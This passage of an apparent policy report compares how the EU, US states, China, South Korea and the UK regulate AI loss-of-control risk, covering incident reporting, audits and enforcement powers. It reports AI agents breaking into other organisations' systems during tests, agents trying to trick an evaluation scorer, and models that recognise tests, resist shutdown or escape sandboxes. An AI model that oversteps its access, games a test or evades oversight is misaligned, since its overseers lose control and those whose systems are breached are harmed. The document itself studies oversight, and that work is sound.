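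Under the duty of prevention, by contrast, the state where a dangerous activity takes place must without delay notify the states likely to be affected by an emergency (Article 17 of the International Law Commission's articles). For an American developer, that state would normally be the United States. An e-mail from OpenAI may help Australia, but it does not fulfil any duty the US government has to warn Australia.

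The EU has some channels that could carry a warning abroad:

- Article 78 of the Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where this is necessary and the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement.
- In its first report, a developer may recommend what the authorities should do, which could include warning another government.
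- For high-risk systems, the European Commission seeks to align its approach with the incident monitor and common reporting framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

None of these obliges anyone to warn a particular state. The first depends on an existing agreement, and the second on the developer's initiative. The OECD's work helps governments compare incidents but does not alert them when one occurs.

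The EU could reply that the United States owes the notice, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. That is largely true, and it makes the gap a less serious criticism of the EU. But if the United States copied Commitment 9 word for word, an American agency would receive the reports, and Australia would still depend on that agency choosing to warn it. Most governments may not have a report to pass on. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

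K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said in October that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents with them immediately. OpenAI promised to alert the affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, but it did not commit to a timeline. Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore that includes incident response. Such arrangements are useful, but a country without one has to rely on the developer to work out whom to contact.

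Lehane told The Straits Times that some governments want a thorough analysis before a company contacts them, while others want to know at once. The Code's own reports already offer a workable answer, since they start with a short notice that marks what is unknown and are followed by updates. A state that adopts Commitment 9 could warn other governments the same way. Within a day of receiving a report, its authority would send a short notice to a designated contact in each country where the report names a victim. The notice could leave out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

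This would have worked for the Medicare portal, where the victim was known. If a model copies itself to servers that nobody can locate, the authority cannot tell which countries are at risk, so it would have to notify all of them.

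## Question six: who supervises and what happens on a breach

A report to the AI Office can help prevent loss of control only if someone there can check it and act on it. The Office checks the reports, and the Commission takes the formal decisions.

### What following the Code proves

The Commission and the AI Board have judged the Code adequate, but following it does not conclusively prove that a developer meets its duties under the Act. A harmonised standard would carry more weight, because under Article 55(2) a developer that followed it would be presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Martino Lena writes that signing the Code already creates a "presumption of compliance", but recital 41 of the 2026 amendments contradicts this.

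Suppose a signatory reports a stolen model after three weeks, although the Code's deadline is five days. The Commission cannot fine the signatory for breaking the Code, because the Code is voluntary. The Commission would have to find a breach of Article 55, which requires reports "without undue delay", and could cite the missed deadline as evidence. A signatory might also follow the Code closely and still have cybersecurity that the Commission considers inadequate.

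Signing the Code has practical advantages. In a notice reposted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), the Commission promises signatories a lighter burden and more legal certainty. Under its 2025 guidelines, the Commission will mainly check whether signatories keep to the Code. Other developers should explain how they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and access. Under Article 101, the Commission considers a developer's commitments under a code when setting a fine.

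The list of signatories has changed little where it matters most. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported at the end of July that Meta had still not signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, but this makes no difference for loss of control because that is the relevant chapter.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code matters more. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that Meta's models, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, were involved in hacking incidents before the Commission sent its first requests. Article 55 still applies to any model with systemic risk that Meta offers in the EU, but because Meta has not promised to file the Code's reports, the AI Office has to find out more for itself.

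### What the AI Office and the public can read

Developers send their documents to the AI Office through a secure platform called EU SEND. The European Commission lists five kinds: notifications of models with systemic risk, requests for reassessment, reports of serious incidents, and the Code's Frameworks and Model Reports. The Act provides for the first three. The Frameworks and Model Reports come from the Code, so signatories send the Office much more without being asked than other developers do.

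The Model Report is the most informative of these documents. It describes the model, explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and documents the tests and safeguards behind that judgement. It also includes any reports from external evaluators. For its most capable models, a signatory must normally update the report at least every six months, and sooner if its reasons for releasing the model no longer hold.

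However, the Code requires the report only by the time the model goes on the market, so a developer could deliver several hundred pages on the morning of the launch. It may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and has an interim version with the main justification. The Office might then not see the detailed evidence until customers had been using the model for about three weeks. This is not a loophole, because the Code has no approval step, but it means the Office can rarely check a developer's decision before it takes effect.

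The public sees less, because Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive details. Some secrecy is justified, since a full description of a company's monitoring would help people, and perhaps models, evade it. But the developer is the first to judge what is necessary. A foreign government that wants to know how thoroughly companies test for loss of control under the Code has to rely on these summaries and on what developers publish voluntarily.

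### From information requests to fines

The Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models increase in severity:

| Power | What the Commission can do | Announced use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Ask for documents and answers by a deadline | Requests in August, further questions in November |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model itself or have independent experts test it | None |
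| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require safeguards, restrict a model, or have the developer withdraw or recall it | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending an information request. The request must include its legal basis, its purpose and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

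The Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access may go beyond what the developer gives its own staff, and the Commission may inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with the model.

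These strong powers suit the problem, because testers who can look inside a running model are more likely to notice when it recognises a test. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of the testers' activity, so that the developer cannot prepare the model for their questions.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it considers their ties to developers, including any contracts in at least the previous twelve months. The regulation does not expressly bar everyone with such a contract. That flexibility is probably necessary, because many of the people who can test for loss of control have worked for those developers.

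#### Stopping a model

Under Article 93, the Commission makes "requests" of developers, but it can fine a developer that ignores one. It can require safeguards if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also accept a developer's own commitments and make them binding.

The other measures in Article 93 concern the market. If the Commission orders a model recalled, Europeans can no longer buy access to it, but the developer can continue to run it in California. A recall therefore does little against a model that escapes during training or internal use. The Commission could try to require safeguards during development, since Article 55 covers risks from development, and it could threaten to close the EU market to a developer that refused. But the Act does not expressly give it the power to halt a training run.

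In a proceeding that may end in a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and may have its outside advisers examine the file. This is fair to the developer but far too slow for an emergency. The implementing regulation therefore allows interim measures in urgent cases, before any proceeding begins, if there is prima facie evidence of a breach. These measures expressly include preventing a model from reaching the market.

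This power is the closest the EU rules come to an emergency brake. It may be open to legal challenge, because the Act's provisions on model developers, as passed in 2024, do not mention interim measures. A developer could argue that the Commission has used an implementing regulation to give itself a new power. The Commission should find out whether the power is legally sound before it needs to use it.

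#### How much a fine would hurt

The Commission can fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion up to 3% of that turnover, or €1.2 billion. The alternative maximum of €15 million applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has five years to impose a fine.

A fine of €1.2 billion equals about 11 days of the company's turnover. If a new model would bring in €6 billion a year, a safety review that delayed its launch by three months would cost the company €1.5 billion in revenue, more than the largest possible fine. If a fifth of the company's turnover came from the EU, losing that market would cost it €8 billion a year. The power to restrict a model is therefore a stronger deterrent than the fine, provided that developers believe the Commission would use it.

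#### More powers over products than over models

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. For these systems, it can inspect a company's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that the Commission can also impose periodic penalty payments. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, mentions the right to interview staff but does not distinguish between systems and models.

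Rijo's article is about a draft of 12 October 2026 on procedure for these systems. The draft covers access to the file and time limits for fines, and the Commission planned to adopt it before the end of the year. The draft is easy to confuse with the separate regulation for models, which has applied since August.

Inspections would be at least as useful for models. An official checking whether a test environment is isolated may need to see the network and talk to the engineers who run it. The Commission can get access to a model's infrastructure as part of an evaluation, but a state that copies the EU rules should also give its authority the right to enter a laboratory.

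### The first four months

The AI Office almost certainly sent its first requests on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, and Borak quoted a Commission spokesman on the requests as early as 26 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

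More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, though according to Mondaq this figure refers to questions about copyright and training data. The questions on safety went to a smaller group that included some of the most advanced developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission had left some developers out because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

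The safety questions covered:

- the security of the models and the buildings and computers that house them
- measures to prevent people, or other AI systems, from stealing a model
- the access that developers give to external evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations
- how developers monitor their models after release.

The mention of theft by AI systems shows that the Office is considering AI thieves as well as human ones. However, none of these reported questions is about how a developer would regain control of a model or shut down all its copies.

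Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system but risks a fine if it answers falsely, while ignoring a request about a model can itself lead to a fine. Nobody has tested this, because every company answered, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. In November, the Office was still analysing the answers.

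#### Questions about the incidents

In October, Euronews reported that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The topics Virkkunen named match those of the August requests, so these may be the same requests.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes a Commission official: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." However, the official considers the Act enforceable if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing.

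The Commission's position allows it to act on the Hugging Face incident, which affected customers in the EU, but it is a poor basis for prevention. Authorities that supervise laboratories working with dangerous viruses check the air filters before a virus escapes. If the Office holds to this position, a developer could run badly isolated tests for months, and the Office would have grounds to enforce the rules only once a model escaped.

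According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the 60-member scientific panel had meanwhile warned Virkkunen that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, that many incidents might go unreported, and that more capable models tended to drift further from their design objectives.

On 6 November the Commission asked further, more direct questions. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked for information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This last question bears directly on loss of control, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra gives good reason to ask it.

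According to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. By early December, the Commission had not announced a formal proceeding or found that any developer had breached the rules.

### Staff and expertise

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Office therefore has between 35 and 40 people to assess the safety of the most advanced models, and a similar number of compliance staff who also deal with other parts of the Act.

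The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts. Soares points out that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although KIRO 7 presents them as already decided.

After the Hugging Face incident this summer, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. If each run's record took ten minutes to read, one official would need about 14 years to check them all, and the Office's whole safety team would need more than four months. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of including any of the three.

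Like any authority of a realistic size, the Office will therefore always depend on developers to search their own records. But it could check whether a search works. For instance, it could ask a developer to hide ten invented break-ins among the records and see how many are found by search staff who haven't been told about them. That would take a few experts a few days.

The Office can also draw on outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as the Office's lead scientific adviser. Part of a recent call for tenders covered the safety and security of AI agents, a subject closer to loss of control than the work on cyber-attacks the Office has already commissioned.

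The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This could help more than several extra inspectors, because an engineer who sees agents access the internet against the rules knows about it months before the Office receives any report.

### EU teams inside the laboratories

In an informal paper in October, Hungary proposed stationing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts where models are built, to take part in development and testing. The team could assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a dangerous model, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), which reports remarks by Hungary's minister for science and technology. The minister said on 1 December that voluntary promises from companies were not enough.

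Finland and Estonia have asked for a plan for serious incidents and an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that the paper also calls for evaluators with security clearance and a network of national contact points in case a developer loses control of a model.

Hungary's proposal addresses the timing of the current arrangement, which is its weakest point. The Model Report arrives when the model is finished, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test. An expert on site in May might have recognised the early warning signs.

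The team would face three difficulties. First, the Commission says it will not enforce the Act during testing, so the team would need either new legislation or the developers' consent. Second, most of the laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials have no authority, so a team there could only advise the company to stop work. Third, the EU would need enough experts. Placing six at each of five developers would take 30 people, almost as many as the whole evaluation unit had in July.

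Experts who spend years in a company may also come to see its problems the way its staff do. Banking supervisors face the same risk and can reduce it by rotating their inspectors.

The proposal is still worth pursuing in a smaller form. Anthropic has committed to having embedded outside evaluators. The EU could ask that some of them report to the AI Office and the company at the same time. This would require consent but no new law, and it would show whether early access reveals anything that the Model Report does not. A country with the laboratories on its own territory could adopt the full Hungarian model much more easily.

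### Penalties or dialogue

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She advised the Office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. She also warned it not to neglect loss of control merely because there had been no visible "warning shot". OpenAI has used the same phrase for the Hugging Face incident.

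In November, several organisations sent EU leaders a second letter, reported by Uuk, asking them to follow up the information requests by using the remaining powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The organisations also want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about things like their computing power and test results.

The Commission prefers what an official described to Soares as a "constructive dialogue", and it has good reasons. The Office needs information that only the developers have, and a company that expects a fine will have its lawyers write every answer. A fine for the summer's incidents would also depend on whether the Act covers testing, which is disputed. If the Commission lost its first case in court, the rules would be weaker than if it had never brought one.

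The less respectable reason is American pressure. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The US government can also restrict the supply of models, and a threat to close the European market deters companies less if Washington may close it first. In June, Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order, and Virkkunen insisted that Europe was not a security risk, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

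This pressure should not be overrated. American authorities are investigating the same companies, and it would be odd for the US government to object to European questions that its own officials are asking. Virkkunen pointed out that several US states have opened inquiries, and Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

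An evaluation under Article 92 would be more useful than either penalties or dialogue. The Commission could choose one advanced model and have independent experts test whether it resists shutdown, recognises tests or escapes a sandbox. If the model were already on the EU market, the dispute about testing before release would not arise. The evaluation would cost the developer little, so the US government would have less reason to object to it than to a fine, and the results would show the Office how far it can trust the Model Reports. Fines would then be appropriate for clear breaches, such as a false answer or a refusal to give access.

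### How much vigilance the EU has shown

The duty of prevention requires monitoring as well as laws and procedures. The EU clearly has the laws and procedures. Its powers of access to a model are among the strongest parts of its rules, and it had the detailed procedure ready within days of gaining the power to enforce those rules.

The monitoring is less convincing so far. The Office was quick to send its first requests, three weeks after it gained its powers. But it took more than three months, until 6 November, to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been. It has asked developers what they do but has not announced any test of whether their answers are true.

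Four months is too short a time to conclude that the EU has failed, especially since the Office is still analysing the first answers. It is fairer to criticise the number of staff, because the EU decides that itself. A union of 27 mostly wealthy states can afford more than 40 safety specialists, and states with more resources are held to a higher standard of care.

The 2027 budget will show whether the Office gets its 38 new posts. Its workload will grow in August 2027, when it can begin enforcing the rules for older models. If by then the Office has neither evaluated an advanced model for loss of control nor publicly explained why it saw no need to, the EU will struggle to argue that it has been vigilant.

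## Applying the six questions to other jurisdictions

A state may choose its own means of preventing harm, so a fair comparison is based on what its rules achieve, not on whether they resemble the EU's. If one country requires developers to test their models for loss of control and another uses government testers, both may do well on the foresight question.

How much a state must do depends on what it hosts:

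- **Developers:** the state has authority over the people who decide how to build, test and use a model. It needs a good answer to all six questions.
- **Large data centres:** the developer's managers may be abroad, but the state can inspect the building and stop the machines. It owes other states care for what happens there.
- **Only users:** the state can do little about training. It should make sure that hospitals and power companies can cope without AI, and pass on warnings.

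A comparison also has to distinguish legal requirements from actual practice. An audit duty that begins in 2028 does not protect anyone in 2026, and a government without any AI law may still have excellent testers.

### Three state laws in the United States

The United States hosts most of the leading developers, so other countries can expect a lot from it. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law in early December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The binding rules come from individual US states. International law treats the acts of these states as acts of the United States, so their laws count in the country's favour, but the federal government cannot excuse a gap by blaming a state legislature.

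California's law came first. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces its full text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both copy much of the California law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
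| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Developers with full duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
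| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The compute threshold in these three states is 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model from the section on reach, which used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, has the full duties in the EU and none in these states. A model trained on the same text would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the states' threshold. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the EU threshold, but none of the three state laws gives authorities that power.

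The revenue threshold is harder to defend, because a company's revenue is a weak indicator of whether it can control its model. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, sell nothing and train a model of any size without having to write a safety framework. It would have to report critical incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

#### Models that evade control

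SB 53 requires large developers to manage "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyber-attacks without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

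California's definition is narrower than the Code's because it sets a minimum level of harm and excludes risks from lawful activities of the federal government. But it counts victims wherever they live. In the earlier example, the developer could argue under EU law for counting only the 2,000 deaths in the EU, while SB 53 would require it to count all 52,000. This makes California's definition the better one for a duty that states owe to one another.

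#### Internal use

SB 53 also covers internal use more clearly than the EU rules do. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, whether or not it plans to sell the model, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers "development, storage, use, or deployment". A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house.

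Every three months, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In the EU, officials might not learn of such a risk until they receive the Model Report.

The duty has weaknesses, since the developer may choose another "reasonable" schedule and the law does not specify what the summary must contain. In New York, the developer needs the supervising office's agreement to use a different schedule, which is a small but useful improvement. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 records that lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure rules and replaced them with confidential summaries. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

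#### No duty to stop

None of the three laws sets a level of risk at which work must stop. Developers must define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe their safeguards, but they don't have to promise to withhold a model. The laws also have no equivalent of the Code's rules on test quality. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" using outside evaluators, but a developer could presumably write that it rarely uses them.

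In California, a large developer that violates its own framework breaks the law. The attorney general only has to compare what the company promised with what it did, whereas the Commission would have to prove a breach of Article 55.

This gives developers a reason to promise little. A company could also remove a promise to pause from its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

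#### Which incidents count

Under all three laws, loss of control or the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. If a model copied its weights out of the company and nobody was hurt, the Code would require a report within five days, but the state laws would probably require none unless the copying involved deception.

Deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report even if it does no harm. The requirement applies if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The EU has no such category, although this kind of deception is one of the clearest early signs of loss of control.

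The Hugging Face attack shows how uncertain this category is. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the attack could count only as deception. OpenAI's agents tried to trick the scorer in a test designed to measure hacking, and one could argue that such a test isn't designed to provoke deception of the developer. But OpenAI could argue that tricking a scorer doesn't subvert its controls. If the attack did count, and the deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI would have had to report it by 4 August under California's rule and by 23 July under New York's. The Code's deadline would have been 25 July.

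#### Penalties and audits

A company with revenue of $40 billion a year earns $1 million in about 13 minutes. The penalties are therefore too small to deter a leading developer, unless the attorney general can prove many violations. These laws give no authority in the three states the power to test a model or stop a training run.

New York has made the most effort to build an authority. It is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which large developers will pay for. Before developing or running a frontier model in New York, these developers must file a statement that names the company, its main owners and a contact person. The fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day. The office can also adopt rules that require more reporting. The final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI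 Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

Whistleblowers have better protection in California. If an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These rights cover only staff whose work deals with the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer in another role who noticed agents on the open internet would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

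Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that Illinois's audit requirement has no counterpart in California or New York. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor unredacted documents. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

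The auditor checks whether the developer does what the law and its own framework require. If the framework promises a monthly test of the stop command, the auditor can ask for the records of twelve tests, but if it doesn't mention a stop command, the auditor has nothing to check. It is also strange that the state, as a supervisor, has a right only to the redacted report.

### The White House Accord

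President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. The companies commit to four layers of control:

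1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer includes a promise that closely fits the summer's incidents. Each company will ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This commits companies to a result, and it applies during training. The Code contains nothing as direct. Unlike the Code, the accord also includes Meta.

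But the signatories face no penalty, and nobody outside the companies has to be told whether they kept their commitments. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It also sets no deadline for reporting incidents and no level of risk at which a company must stop. The accord is best treated as evidence that outside checks are feasible. Six large companies have said they can have outsiders check their controls, so their government can hardly claim that a law requiring this would ask too much.

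The accord follows a similar federal step in June, which is also voluntary. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an executive order that lets developers submit certain frontier models to the government for review before release.

### Washington's campaign against state laws

The federal government has also tried to remove state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband funding. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. Colorado nevertheless rewrote its AI law before any court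 had ruled on the suits challenging it.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act in Congress would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It might have overridden Illinois's audit requirement. In November, one of the bill's two sponsors published a summary under which stricter state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls it unclear what Congress will do about AI.

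This dispute matters for the duty of prevention because the United States can meet that duty through its states. If the federal government overrode state laws without replacing them, the country would be left with little more than voluntary promises.

### China

China hosts several leading developers and regulates them closely, mostly for purposes other than preventing loss of control. Its main binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The measures therefore exclude internal use more clearly than the AI Act does.

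Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. In practice this works as an approval, which the EU does not require for any general-purpose model. The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, including forbidden political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, but not loss of control. Officials can therefore block a chatbot's launch over what it writes about politics, while the standard does not call for checking whether it resists shutdown.

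China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 addresses loss of control more directly. A national standards committee and the country's computer emergency centre published it in September 2025. It treats loss of human control as a serious risk, including the possibility that models will acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power, and it recommends that people keep the ability to intervene. The framework is guidance, so developers are not legally required to follow it.

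China's reporting deadlines are much shorter than the EU's. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. An AI agent that broke into a Chinese company's servers could trigger such a report, but a model that only ignored its operators' instructions might not. The reports go to Chinese authorities, and the rules do not require them to warn other countries.

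China has strong enforcement powers. Officials can demand explanations of a model's training data and algorithms, and can have a service suspended. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, fines can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). China could therefore enforce rules on loss of control, but it has not yet written any binding ones.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers of the largest AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, as in the American state laws, and a system must also meet further conditions, such as using the most advanced technology.

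The act probably does not cover a developer that uses its model only internally, because it applies to businesses that provide AI or use it in their products and services. The phrase "throughout the system's life" seems to include internal use, but it binds only the businesses the act covers. The act does not mention loss of control, and Article 32 sets no deadline for reporting an incident.

The ministry can inspect a company's premises and order it to correct or stop a violation. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, which a company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in every 16 seconds. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry's main power is therefore the order to stop, which only helps if the company obeys.

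### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced self-replication tests that few governments could have. These tests provide some of the best public evidence on any part of loss of control.

AISI tests models only if their developers agree, so it could not require Anthropic to give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release. It also cannot require safeguards or delay a release when a model does poorly in its tests.

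Other British laws cover parts of the problem. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to computers a crime, and another law requires operators of essential services to report serious disruptions to their networks within 72 hours. Neither requires a developer to look for loss of control.

Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, has its headquarters in London, so the British government cannot defend itself by saying that the country only uses AI. If a model escaped from a British laboratory, the government would have to explain why it set up an institute that understood the danger but gave it no power to act.

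### The results side by side

The table judges the rules on paper for loss of control. Only the last row also considers practice.

| Question | EU | United States | China | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Good for models on the market; unclear for internal use | Good for internal use in three states; gaps for smaller models and low-revenue companies | Public services only | Largest systems, if the developer provides them to others | No duty on developers |
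| Foresight | Good: compulsory assessment with rules for tests | Partial: developers choose their methods | Weak: compulsory assessment covers other risks | Partial: general duty to assess risks | Partial: expert state testing, if developers agree |
| Limit | Partial: developers set it and must stop there | Weak: developers need not set one | Weak: approval before launch, but for other risks | Weak: ministry can stop violations | None |
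| Safeguards | Good, though developers choose most of them | Partial: developers must keep their own promises | Weak: guidance only | Partial: general duty to reduce risks | None required |
| Warning | Partial: 2 to 15 days, usually after harm | Partial: 72 hours or 15 days, and some deception without harm | Partial: 1 to 4 hours, for cybersecurity incidents | Weak: no deadline | Weak: essential services only |
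| Vigilance | Strong powers, hardly used so far | Small penalties; no state power to test models | Strong powers, used for other purposes | Power to inspect; tiny fines | Strong expertise, no powers |

The weak American answer on the limit is the most important cell, because more of the dangerous work happens in the United States than anywhere else. The federal government can restrict a model, as its national security order to Anthropic in June showed. But it uses this power case by case, without a published criterion, so other countries have no assurance that it will act when the danger is mainly to them, and developers cannot plan for restrictions.

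As the row on warning shows, every jurisdiction directs reports to its own authorities, but none requires those authorities to warn the countries at risk. New York comes closest, since its office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", which could be read to include foreign ones. California's law mentions only American recipients.

Britain and South Korea are almost opposites on vigilance. Britain's AISI could tell a minister that a model resists shutdown, but the minister would have no AI law to act under. The Korean ministry could order a company to correct a violation, but it would need expertise like AISI's to know what to order. The two countries could lend each other staff at little cost.

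The EU has the best answers on foresight and safeguards, but other jurisdictions do better on several points:

- **Internal use:** California, New York and Illinois cover it expressly, and developers must report on it regularly.
- **Foreign victims:** the American definition of catastrophic risk counts harm in any country.
- **Broken promises:** a large developer that breaks its own framework in California can be penalised for that alone.
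- **Deception:** the three state laws make some cases reportable before anyone suffers harm.
- **Audits:** Illinois will have outsiders check every year whether a developer follows its framework. The Code has outsiders test models, but the people who check the company's risk management may be its own internal auditors.

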